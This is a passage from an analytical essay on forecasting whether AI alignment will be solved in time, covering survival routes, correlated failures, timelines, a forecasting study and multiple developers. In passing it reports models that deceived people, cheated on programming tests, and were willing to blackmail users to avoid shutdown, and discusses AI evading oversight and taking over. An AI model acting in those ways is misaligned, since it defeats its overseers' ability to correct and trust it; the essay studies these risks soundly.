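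His pessimism depends on the time available and the number of attempts. He says that nothing on his list is impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He could therefore say that alignment is solvable but that almost certainly no one will solve it in time.

### Routes to survival that need no alignment

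*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI, three of which do not depend on AI having acceptable goals.

In a *technical plateau*, researchers never learn how to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a *cultural plateau*, they could learn how, but humanity bans such AI. The ban might follow public debate, persuasion by AI systems, or a large accident that frightens everyone but that humanity survives. Under *oversight*, powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people always detect and disable it in time.

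The remaining route is *alignment*, and even this requires only that powerful AI not want to destroy humanity. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave Earth to explore space. If a superintelligence flew away, Carlsmith would say that people had handled the problem but not solved it, because they couldn't get the AI to do anything for them.

Their definition of survival is broad too. Doom includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. But humanity survives if AI systems govern the world and leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, which many forecasters would count as an AI takeover. They also consider a period of a few thousand years, far longer than most surveys do.

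Humanity is doomed only if all four routes fail, so the chance of doom is the product of four chances of failure. If each is 0.9, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, or about 66%. If each is 0.5, it is 0.0625, or about 6%. If each is 0.1, it is one in ten thousand. The highest of these chances of doom is 6,561 times the lowest. (Cappelen and colleagues apply that ratio to survival, which must be a slip, because the chances of survival are about 34% and 99.99%, a ratio of less than three.)

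Two of their imaginary forecasters are worth following through all four steps. The "moderate optimist" gives every route a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. The "alignment fan" gives 10% to a technical plateau, 20% to a ban, 50% to alignment and 40% to oversight, again assuming that the earlier routes have failed. Multiplying along the way gives the share of possible futures in which each route saves humanity:

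| What happens | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan |
|---|---|---|
| A technical plateau saves humanity | 50% | 10% |
| A ban saves humanity | 25% | 18% |
| Alignment saves humanity | 12.5% | 36% |
| Oversight saves humanity | 6.25% | 14.4% |
| Humanity does not survive | 6.25% | 21.6% |

Both forecasters think alignment has a 50% chance of working if humanity needs it. But the optimist expects to need it in only a quarter of possible futures, because a plateau or a ban usually makes it unnecessary. The alignment fan assigns almost three times as high a probability to alignment saving humanity, and more than three times as high a probability to doom. A high estimate of the chance that alignment saves humanity can therefore reflect pessimism about everything else. The optimist could truthfully report a 94% chance of survival, a 50% chance that alignment works if needed, or a 12.5% chance that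 alignment is what saves humanity.

AI has recently improved faster than most forecasters expected, so a 50% chance of a technical plateau looks much too high. Cutting it to 10% and keeping the optimist's other numbers raises the chance of doom from about 6% to 11%. Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%, and it is hard to get below that without being very confident about something. To get the risk down to 5%, someone who gives a plateau or a ban an 80% chance of saving humanity must be 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if both failed, because 0.20 × 0.25 is 5%.

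### When the failures are connected

Multiplying is correct only if each number is the chance that a route fails given that all the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues say so, but this is easy to forget. A person might consider each route separately, give each a 50% chance of failing, and multiply as if they were four coin tosses.

If the failures are connected, the chance of doom could be very different. Four routes that each fail half the time could all fail together, which would make the chance of doom 50%. They could also fail in different cases, so that at least one always works and the chance of doom is zero. If each of the four routes fails 90% of the time, the chance of doom could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

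Alignment and oversight probably tend to fail together. An AI in conflict with humanity has a reason to evade oversight, and one that has learned to hide its aims during training may also hide them from its overseers. If oversight fails 80% of the time after alignment has failed, and the other three chances stay at 50%, the chance of doom rises from 6.25% to 10%.

Success on one route can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, the survivors might have demanded a ban. Good oversight in the short run could therefore make a ban less likely. This is a poor reason to allow accidents, since even smaller ones do great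 harm and might not lead to a ban. But an estimate of the overall risk has to account for how the four routes affect each other, as well as how likely each is to succeed.

### Whether survival needs a solution

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, doubts that "solved" is a useful category. When somebody asked him whether researchers would solve alignment in time, he compared the question to asking whether engineers would solve "the rocket alignment problem" before launching the first rocket to the Moon. He thought the important question was whether the rocket would get there. He also wasn't sure that the goal was to align the first AGI, and suggested looking at how much of what AI systems control ends up serving human purposes.

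He could still make a forecast without the word. He said he didn't know which way he would bet on humans going extinct within a century because of misaligned AI, which suggests a probability near 50%. His suggested alternative is a proportion, which could be mistaken for a probability. A world in which 60% of AI-controlled resources serve human purposes is different from a 60% chance that all of them do.

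Carlsmith partly agrees. In his notes, the problem counts as solved if a superintelligence is safe, even if nobody has proved or knows that it is. But a rocket to the Moon makes one trip to a known destination, whereas developers will probably keep building more capable AI. If the first superintelligence turned out well by luck, that would be little evidence about the next one, whereas developers who succeeded because they understood what they were doing would have a better chance of succeeding again. So the distinction between arriving safely and having a solution seems worth keeping.

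In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that humanity might avoid catastrophe through luck. He assumes that the field studying catastrophic risk from misaligned AI essentially stops growing and has no very surprising insights, but still gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. He presents this lower bound as a reason to work harder, since small improvements could make a difference.

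Karnofsky's story has two stages. Developers first need to make AI of roughly human ability safe, which might be easy. Training on human text could give an AI the ordinary idea of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and companies could train other AI systems to look for its faults. Developers then have to prevent anybody from deploying something more dangerous. Safe AI systems might help by finding a cheap method of aligning more advanced AI, by demonstrating the danger so clearly that governments step in, or by patching security holes so well that even very capable AI can't escape. Only the cheap method would come close to a full solution. Karnofsky expects any success to look messy from close up, and compares it to a bednet that has gaping holes but may still keep somebody from getting malaria.

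Karnofsky also lists the main objections. AI might surpass human ability before safe human-level systems can help, or human-level AI might already have ambitions of its own. Attack might also be so much easier than defense that dangerous systems would win even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them. He gives each objection less than a 50% chance of being right, but together they could still make his story unlikely. If each had a 40% chance, independently of the others, and any one were enough to make his story fail, the chance of it holding would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, which is still more than 10%.

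David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is far more optimistic. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. Even then, he thinks humanity is at least 92% likely to survive, though it may not stay in control.

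The usual reply is that survival without a full solution may not last. A ban works only while people enforce it, and the technology keeps getting easier to build. Yudkowsky expected that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. He argued that agreement among the big developers would only delay the problem unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about the long run. They mention the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, but no ban prompted by an accident has yet lasted a thousand years. Each success at oversight also encourages developers to try something more powerful.

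Small risks also add up. If the chance of doom is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

This reply is strong against anyone who expects a ban or imperfect oversight to hold forever, but it proves less than it seems to. The risk need not stay the same every year. If it started at 0.1% and halved annually, the total over all time would be only about 0.2%. Karnofsky thinks the risk could fall roughly like this, because people with many safe AI systems could use them to suppress dangerous ones. A ban could also end well if researchers used the time to find a full solution. Carlsmith's definition of a solution doesn't guarantee safety even for the next few decades, so people who had one would still need to avoid catastrophe over the same long future, although with superintelligent help.

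### Current models, automated researchers and superintelligence

Even people who want a full solution can mean different things by progress, because the difficulty of alignment depends on how capable the AI is. Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike, both researchers at Anthropic, have each written about three levels of capability: the models that existed when they wrote, an AI that can do alignment research as well as a person, and superintelligence.

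Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's project to solve superintelligence alignment within four years, published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. A year earlier, he had been worried because companies were using much more reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards, and some of the resulting models lied or cheated on programming tests. One reason Karnofsky had given for his hopeful story was that the models of his day had received only tiny amounts of such training.

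Leike now thought the problem looked manageable. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI tries to get the model under test to misbehave and another judges how the model behaved. For example, the model might face an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as the best of them. Leike's team estimated that little of this progress came from models behaving better because they recognized they were being tested. He calls the measure very imperfect, though the best available.

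Hubinger was just as positive about the models of the time, calling most of them "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He would probably even choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection over those of a typical human, though he thought it a close call. But he was very worried about alignment in the future.

Both men do not extend the good news to superintelligence, for the same reason. People can still read what current models write and tell whether the models have misbehaved, so they can find a fault, fix it and check again. This stops working if the AI does things too complicated for anybody to judge. Leike says that researchers have been doing alignment "on easy mode", and that the hard problem remains unsolved.

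Hubinger also estimated the chance of a catastrophic problem from three kinds of training. In early 2024 he put it at 5–10% for learning from huge amounts of text, 10–15% for reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character, and 20–25% for training AI to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a company. By 2025 he had cut the figure for learning from text to 1–5%. He still worried most about training for long-term goals because companies had done little of it yet, and the success of current models therefore gave him little evidence about its danger.

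Adding these percentages could overstate the total risk, because several problems could occur in the same future. If the two figures he didn't revise still held, the chance of at least one catastrophic problem would be between 20% and 45%. That range is compatible with his later estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, because the later estimate covers a narrower outcome and a limited period.

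The two researchers differ most about the stage between current models and superintelligence. Leike argues that humans can leave the problem of aligning superintelligence to an AI if they build one that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Humans could check its work because alignment research is their own field. If humans could find a way to align superintelligence, so could an AI that matches them.

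Hubinger calls this "a very good plan" but doesn't think it is enough. Making the automated researcher trustworthy might require solving some of the hard problems first. Human researchers might still have to do much of the work when those problems arrive, and they can't judge an AI's research on problems they haven't studied. A race between developers might also leave too little time. Leike also worries about time, because AI that speeds up alignment research can speed up everything else.

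Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment under Leike's essay, is that thousands of copies of the same AI would tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. Human scientists catch one another's errors partly because they make different ones. Leike suggests having AI systems replicate the most interesting results many times, but replication by the same model wouldn't remove an error that all the copies share.

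| Success on | Leike, January 2026 | Hubinger, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models of the time | Much better aligned than a few months before | Mostly well aligned |
| A human-level automated researcher | In sight, and people can check its work | A very good goal, but some hard problems may come first |
| Superintelligence | Unsolved, but looks increasingly solvable | Unsolved, and possibly as hard as the Apollo program or harder |

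Nearly all these statements are compatible. In 1961, engineers could have correctly said that a Moon landing was unsolved, very difficult and solvable. Leike and Hubinger disagree most clearly about how much of the hard part people can leave to the automated researcher, and even there they differ mainly in emphasis. Both disagree more plainly with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his safety job because he expects alignment more or less by default.

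Someone who shared the outlook of both men might be 95% confident that developers can keep models like those of 2025 well behaved. The same person might see a 70% chance of a trustworthy automated researcher. If there is one, they might give it a 40% chance of finding a full solution in time, and if not, they might give people a 10% chance. The chance of a full solution in time would then be 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 31%.

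## Success before a deadline and success at any time

A solution to alignment "in time" involves two dates, the date when somebody finds the solution and the date when people need it. Forecasters often mention only one of them, or neither. People use the sentence "alignment will be solved" for at least four claims:

- Alignment is solvable in principle, meaning that some method would work whether or not anyone ever finds it.
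- Somebody will find a full solution some day.
- Somebody will find one by a given year, such as 2050.
- Somebody will find one before superintelligence arrives.

People can find a solution only if one exists, and finding one by 2050 counts as finding one some day. So a consistent forecaster's probability that a solution exists must be at least as high as their probability that people will ever find one, which must be at least as high as their probability that people will find one by 2050. Finding a solution before superintelligence could be more or less likely than finding one by 2050. A solution found in 2040 would meet the 2050 deadline but come too late if superintelligence arrived in 2030. If superintelligence arrived in 2080, a solution found in 2060 would come in time despite missing the 2050 deadline. Yudkowsky accepts that a solution exists but almost completely rejects the claim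 that people will find it before superintelligence.

### The race between two dates

Let T_A be the date of the first full solution and T_C the date when dangerous AI arrives, which here means superintelligence. The chance of success in time is then

P(T_A < T_C)

An event that never happens has an infinitely late date, so if nobody ever builds superintelligence, any solution counts as in time, even though nobody needed one. The formula also doesn't give the chance of survival, since people could survive without a solution or die despite one.

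In an invented example, a forecaster expects the solution around 2037, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and superintelligence around 2032, with a standard deviation of 5 years. Both dates follow a normal distribution, the bell curve on which about 68% of cases fall within one standard deviation of the average. The dates are independent, so learning one wouldn't change the forecast for the other.

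The gap between the dates, T_A − T_C, then follows a bell curve too. Its average is 5 years and its standard deviation is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 years. The solution is in time if the gap is below zero. Zero is 5 ÷ 11.2, or about 0.45, standard deviations below the average, and about 33% of a bell curve lies below that point.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Solved some day | Almost 100% |
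| Solved by 2050 | 90% |
| Solved by 2030 | 24% |
| Solved before superintelligence arrives | 33% |

The same person could estimate a 90% chance that alignment is solved at some point and a 33% chance that it is solved before superintelligence arrives. They could give the 33% estimate even if they expect the solution to come five years after superintelligence, because both dates are very uncertain. In a third of cases, the solution comes early enough, or superintelligence late enough, for the solution to arrive first.

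Bell curves have no lower limit, and these two give each event about a 16% chance of happening before 2027. Neither had happened by December 2026. Removing those cases and scaling up the rest cuts the chance of success in time from 33% to about 25%, because many of the cases where the solution came first had it arriving before 2027. The chance of a solution by 2050 falls only from 90% to 88%. So a forecaster who still gives the 33% they chose a few years ago may be contradicting their own beliefs, even if nothing surprising has happened since.

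### If AI speeds up the research

The date superintelligence arrives and the date alignment is solved are probably not independent. Fast progress in AI brings superintelligence closer, and it may also speed up alignment research. This link can lower the chance of solving alignment in time, even though it sounds helpful.

Suppose the average dates stay at 2037 for the solution and 2032 for superintelligence, but the two dates now have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the gap shrinks from 11.2 to 8.7 years, and the chance of success in time falls from 33% to 28%. This forecaster expects the solution to come five years too late, so success depends on luck, such as superintelligence taking longer than expected. With the correlation, the solution will probably take longer in those cases too. For someone who expected the solution to come first, the same correlation would raise the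 chance of success.

AI's help with research improves the odds if it brings the solution forward by more than it brings superintelligence forward. In the original example, moving the average date of the solution from 2037 to 2031 and changing nothing else raises the chance of success in time to 54%. Making both average dates six years earlier leaves the chance at 33%.

The help may also come late, since an AI that can do alignment research is probably not far from superintelligence. Suppose such an AI arrives two years before superintelligence, when human researchers working alone would still need ten years to solve alignment. It would then have to make the work go more than five times as fast. That requirement is the same whatever year superintelligence arrives, so a person could have no idea whether it will come in 2028 or 2048 and still be fairly sure whether alignment will be solved first.

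### If failure ends the research

The estimate of "almost 100%" that alignment will be solved some day assumes that researchers can keep working after superintelligence arrives. They can't do that if it kills them, and probably can't do much if it rules them.

If research always ended when superintelligence arrived before a solution, the chance of a solution some day would fall from almost 100% to 33%, the same as the chance of success in time. The chance of a solution by 2050 would also fall to about 33%, since superintelligence nearly always arrives before 2050 in this example. If research ended in only 60% of the cases where superintelligence came first, and researchers eventually found a solution in the other 40%, the chance of a solution some day would be 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.40, or about 60%.

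People who are sure that researchers will eventually solve alignment, as they have other hard problems, may be thinking of fields where researchers can survive their mistakes. Many pilots died in early aircraft, but designers could study the wreckage. Whether alignment is like this depends on how bad the first failures are, which is separate from how hard the problem is.

### Fourteen people and a whiteboard

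The 2037 date in the example comes from a meeting in London in summer 2022, where fourteen people discussed AI safety. Each drew on a whiteboard when they expected AGI, and their combined estimate was close to the one on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Some spoke of the stress of impending doom. The group then drew when they expected someone to solve alignment. Very few had ever tried to work this out, and the few who answered gave dates no later than 2037, which the organizers found remarkably hopeful.

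The organizers turned these answers into a bell curve centered on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and compared it with Metaculus's forecast for a weak form of AGI. The solution came first 58.73% of the time, though a handful of guesses on a whiteboard can't support two decimal places. The invented example uses the same curve for the solution and gets 33%, so the whole difference comes from the date the solution is compared with. Weak AGI is much easier to reach than superintelligence, so a solution that arrived after weak AGI might still be in time.

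The organizers then used their curve to adjust estimates of p(doom). They averaged figures from 24 researchers, which gave 28.73%, and reduced that average according to the chance of a solution by the year AGI arrived. They assumed that a solution would have a 90% chance of leading to human flourishing. If AGI arrived in 2037, when their curve gives a 50% chance of a solution by then, the risk would be 28.73% × (1 − 0.50 × 0.90), or about 16%.

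This calculation probably counts the chance of solving alignment twice, because a researcher who puts the risk at 29% has usually already allowed for the chance that somebody solves alignment first. The 24 researchers also estimated different things. Several figures covered only the years before 2070, one was for human extinction before 2100, and one was recorded as a 30% chance of success. A reader objected that the two dates were very unlikely to be independent, and the organizers agreed that the calculation was only an illustration.

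They did see that predicting when alignment will be solved requires a test of whether it has been solved. They suggested asking fifteen recognized experts how confident they were that a proposed method would make advanced AI increase human flourishing, and setting a threshold such as 85%. Without such a test, two people who both say 2037 may be predicting different events.

### Letting either date come first

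A modeler with a background in health economics, who writes as Froolow, built the race into a full model of AI risk. Froolow started from a 2021 model by Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Froolow compared this to watching one runner jump hurdles alone and asking only whether the runner will finish, when in a real race it matters who finishes first.

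Froolow's version of the race is between three events: a catastrophe from AI that has escaped human control, a solution to alignment, and any other disaster that would end the race, such as a deadly pandemic or permanent totalitarian rule. Froolow took the dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk and simulated the race thousands of times.

The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060. In a model that uses only the medians, the solution always comes a few years after the catastrophe. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first, and the simulation gives their answers some weight. Allowing for either order cut the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

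Much of the drop in AI risk came from other disasters happening before AI could do its damage, so the future as a whole did not become a third safer. Froolow also models a solution as a single event that cuts the risk from out-of-control AI to zero, and lists this as a weakness. If the respondents had already allowed for future alignment research when they estimated the risk, the model counts that research twice, as the whiteboard calculation does. The 6.7% is less reliable than the lesson about method, which is that two forecasters can agree on every input and still differ by a third because one compared average dates and the other let the dates vary.

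In the model, delaying the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to find a solution.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problem of aligning superintelligence within four years. It gave the work to a new Superalignment team, led by Leike and by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. The plan already relied on the human-level automated researcher that Leike was still recommending in 2026, according to the podcast interview AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

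The goal had an unusually clear deadline of July 2027. But a fixed date is only a proxy for the deadline that matters, which is the arrival of superintelligence. The team could finish on schedule and still be too late if superintelligence arrived in early 2027, or finish a decade late and still be in time if it arrived in 2045.

What would count as success was less clear than the date. Leike said in another interview that year that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and that perhaps nobody alive could. He thought the team needed to solve an easier problem, aligning the next generation of models. If OpenAI had a trustworthy automated researcher running in July 2027 but no method yet for aligning superintelligence, Leike might reasonably call that most of the way to success, while someone who took the announcement literally would call it a failure.

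Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team more than three years before its deadline, so the question never arose. The company has kept working on safety but has repeatedly reorganized the work. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026 as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, after a long series of similar exits and disbanded teams. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

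Another team or company could still solve the problem by July 2027, but there is little sign that a solution is close. Leike still called the hard part unsolved in January 2026. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's present chief scientist, wrote about the challenge of keeping increasingly capable AI aligned and called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

An estimate of success by a given date can quickly become outdated. The invented forecaster's bell curve gives a 17% chance of a solution by the middle of 2027. Once the forecaster learns that nobody has found one by the start of that year, the chance drops to about 1.5%, although the forecaster may be just as hopeful about a solution by 2037.

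### How risk adds up

A longer horizon makes a solution more likely, but it also gives disaster more time to happen. If the chance of catastrophe is r in every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A constant risk of 0.5% a year gives these totals:

| Horizon | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 5% | 95% |
| By 2100 | 31% | 69% |
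| A thousand years | Over 99% | Under 1% |

Two people could agree about every year, yet one could sound relaxed by quoting the top row and the other desperate by quoting the bottom row.

The yearly risk doesn't have to stay constant, though, and in Karnofsky's hopeful story it falls over time. It may rise first, because today's AI probably can't kill everyone, and then drop sharply once people have built superintelligence and either lost control of it or learned how to keep it under control.

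Uncertainty about the rate also matters, even if the true rate never changes. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the risk is 1% every year and that it is zero. The average for the first year is 0.5%, as before, and the total over ten years is almost the same, at 4.8%. But the total by 2100 is 26% rather than 31%, and over a thousand years it is 50% rather than more than 99%. If the risk is zero, a catastrophe will never happen, and each safe year is a little more evidence that it is zero. Compounding a best guess for the yearly risk therefore overstates the total risk, and the error grows with the length of the period.

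### Twenty-two people who could not agree about 2100

The best evidence on how the time horizon affects real forecasts comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together people who disagreed about AI. The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and followed up on the institute's 2022 tournament. The institute calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

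The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them. The two groups were chosen to disagree, so the size of the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

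The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and met in pairs by video every two weeks, where each had to summarize the other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

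The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another's forecast fell partly because they moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which the question did not cover. At the end, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

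Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. They calculated that learning whether evaluators had found this would narrow a typical pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by an expected 1.2 points or so. For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

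The groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider set of harms over a thousand years. These harms, all caused by AI, included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The full results also give forecasts for these harms by 2100, so readers can separate the effect of changing the event from the effect of changing the time horizon.

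| Event caused by AI | Horizon | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Over 60% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any of the wider set of harms | By 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the wider set of harms | Within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Most of the convergence in ratios comes from widening the event. The concerned group's figure is about 170 times the skeptics' in the first row, less than five times in the third, and 1.3 times in the last. In percentage points, however, widening the event increases the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer horizon narrows it, to 10. Ratios are better for comparing how rare the groups think an event is, and percentage points for comparing how much probability they disagree about.

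The two groups also expect the harm at different times. The figures below divide the thousand years into three periods. The yearly rates are approximate averages calculated from the medians, and they assume that these harms have not yet happened.

| Period | Concerned | Yearly | Skeptics | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
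| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |

(The skeptics' three figures add up to about 40%, more than their 30% for the whole period, because medians of separate answers need not add up.)

Neither group expected the risk to stay constant. If the concerned group's rate before 2100 continued for a thousand years, harm would be over 99% likely, yet they put it at 40%. They expected a few dangerous decades, then very little danger for those who got through them. The skeptics expected less danger this century, slightly more in the next, and a risk that tapered off slowly after that.

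In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, concerned participants and skeptics both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that society would take a long time to adopt what laboratories had built. One skeptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Some participants didn't regard displacement as bad, and the institute acknowledged that its definition of takeover might not match people's ideas of a good or bad future.

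The skeptics gave extinction by 2100 a low probability partly because they expected slow AI progress. They may have underestimated its speed. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The skeptics also doubted that AI would develop goals that required killing everyone, and they thought society would respond to early signs of danger. If slow progress were their only reason, faster progress would bring much of their later risk into this century, but given these other reasons, a skeptic could expect powerful AI centuries sooner and still give extinction a low probability.

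The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in 2025. Its abstract, included in the Wharton School's profile of one of the researchers, *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, covers two studies and reports that neither group changed its long-term estimates. The gap between the groups' estimates was smaller for questions about the more distant future. For 2500 and later, both groups put the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI at 30–40%.

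That agreement is easy to overstate. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* presents the skeptics' 30% as evidence that even they see a real chance of catastrophe. This is true if "catastrophe" includes a world in which nearly everyone is alive but miserable. Two people who both see a 30% chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years may also want very different things done this year, if one expects the danger in the 2040s and the other in the 2400s.

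The study also asked how likely it was that, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Experts chosen by the concerned side would decide whether this had happened. The median answer was 5% in both groups, even though their initial estimates of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 250. If there were such a solution, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25% to 2%, while the skeptics wouldn't change their forecasts. The concerned group thought a solution by 2030 was very unlikely, but still gave humanity about a 75% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from AI this century.

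## Success at one laboratory and success across all developers

A solution to alignment protects people only from the AI of developers who use it. An estimate of success therefore depends on its scope, the set of AI systems that have to be aligned. Four scopes are common:

| What has to be aligned | When that is enough |
|---|---|
| One model | Nobody runs any other AI that is dangerous |
| All systems of the leading laboratory | The first aligned superintelligence can protect everyone |
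| All systems of at least one developer | That developer can restrain the others, or get them to use its method, in time |
| All systems of every developer able to build dangerous AI | Even if a single misaligned system could do irreversible harm |

People who call a model aligned usually mean the released version. Its developer will also have trained other versions, some of which may be much worse. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, according to *Alignment is not solved*, and Anthropic fixed most of this before release. A misaligned version that is never released could still do damage inside the company, especially if employees let it write code or help train the next model.

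Success at every developer implies success at the leading laboratory, which implies success at one or more developers. A consistent forecaster's probabilities must therefore stay the same or rise in that order. Which kind of success matters most depends on how the world works.

If the first aligned superintelligence could find and stop every dangerous AI that came later, success at the leading developer would be enough, even if the others were careless. Success at the developer in third place might matter little, because a misaligned AI built by the leader could take over first.

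If any misaligned system could do irreversible harm, for instance by releasing a pathogen that nobody can defend against, the outcome would depend on the least careful developer, however careful the others were.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much of the world's resources, such as computing power, money, factories and weapons, aligned systems hold. A misaligned AI with 1% of the world's computing power might achieve little against aligned systems with the other 99%, but with 40% it might win. The share that aligned systems need depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend. Shlegeris's question about how much of what AI systems control serves human purposes suits this middle case best.

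### Five developers and one problem

In an invented example, five developers can build dangerous AI. There is a 70% chance that alignment is easy, in which case each developer has a 98% chance of success, and a 30% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 50% chance. In either case, the developers succeed or fail independently of one another.

- One named developer succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 84%.
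- At least one succeeds with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.02⁵) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 99%.
- All five succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.98⁵ + 0.3 × 0.5⁵, or about 64%.

Someone who knew only the 84% figure might treat the five developers as independent and raise it to the fifth power, which gives a 41% chance that all five succeed. The table shows how much this mistake changes each answer. If the five developers hold equal resources, the middle rows also give the chance that aligned systems hold at least 60% or 80% of the total.

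| Who succeeds | Correct | Wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99% | 99.99% |
| At least three | 85% | 97% |
| One named developer | 84% | 84% |
| At least four | 75% | 81% |
| All five | 64% | 41% |

Assuming that developers succeed or fail independently makes success everywhere look too unlikely and failure everywhere look far too unlikely. The chance that all five fail is about 1 in 107, but the calculation that assumes independence gives about 1 in 8,400. Developers that share the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

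One developer's success or failure should therefore change the forecast for the rest. If the first developer succeeds, alignment is more likely to be easy, and the second's chance of success rises from 84% to 89%. If the first fails, the second's chance drops to 54%.

Besides facing the same difficult problem, real developers train similar kinds of AI on much the same human writing, then use reinforcement learning to improve it. They also read each other's research and hire each other's staff. A flaw in a shared method, or a remedy for it, could therefore appear at every developer. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that experiments the year before had found models from across the industry willing to blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The improvement Leike saw in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models later in 2025 extended to Google's. *OpenAI-HuggingFace*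 (2026) describes how researchers got GLM 5.2, another developer's model, to repeat all four steps of misbehavior from an incident involving OpenAI.

Developers differ most in how much effort they put into safety. Suppose the fifth company neglects safety and succeeds with probability 0.6 if alignment is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. The chance that all five succeed falls from 64% to 39%, while the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 99% to 98%. Two forecasters could therefore argue about a reckless company without noticing that it affects one of their estimates far more than the other.

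The number of developers has a similar effect. With a hundred developers like the original five, at least one would almost certainly succeed, but the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 9%.

### When aligned AI spreads

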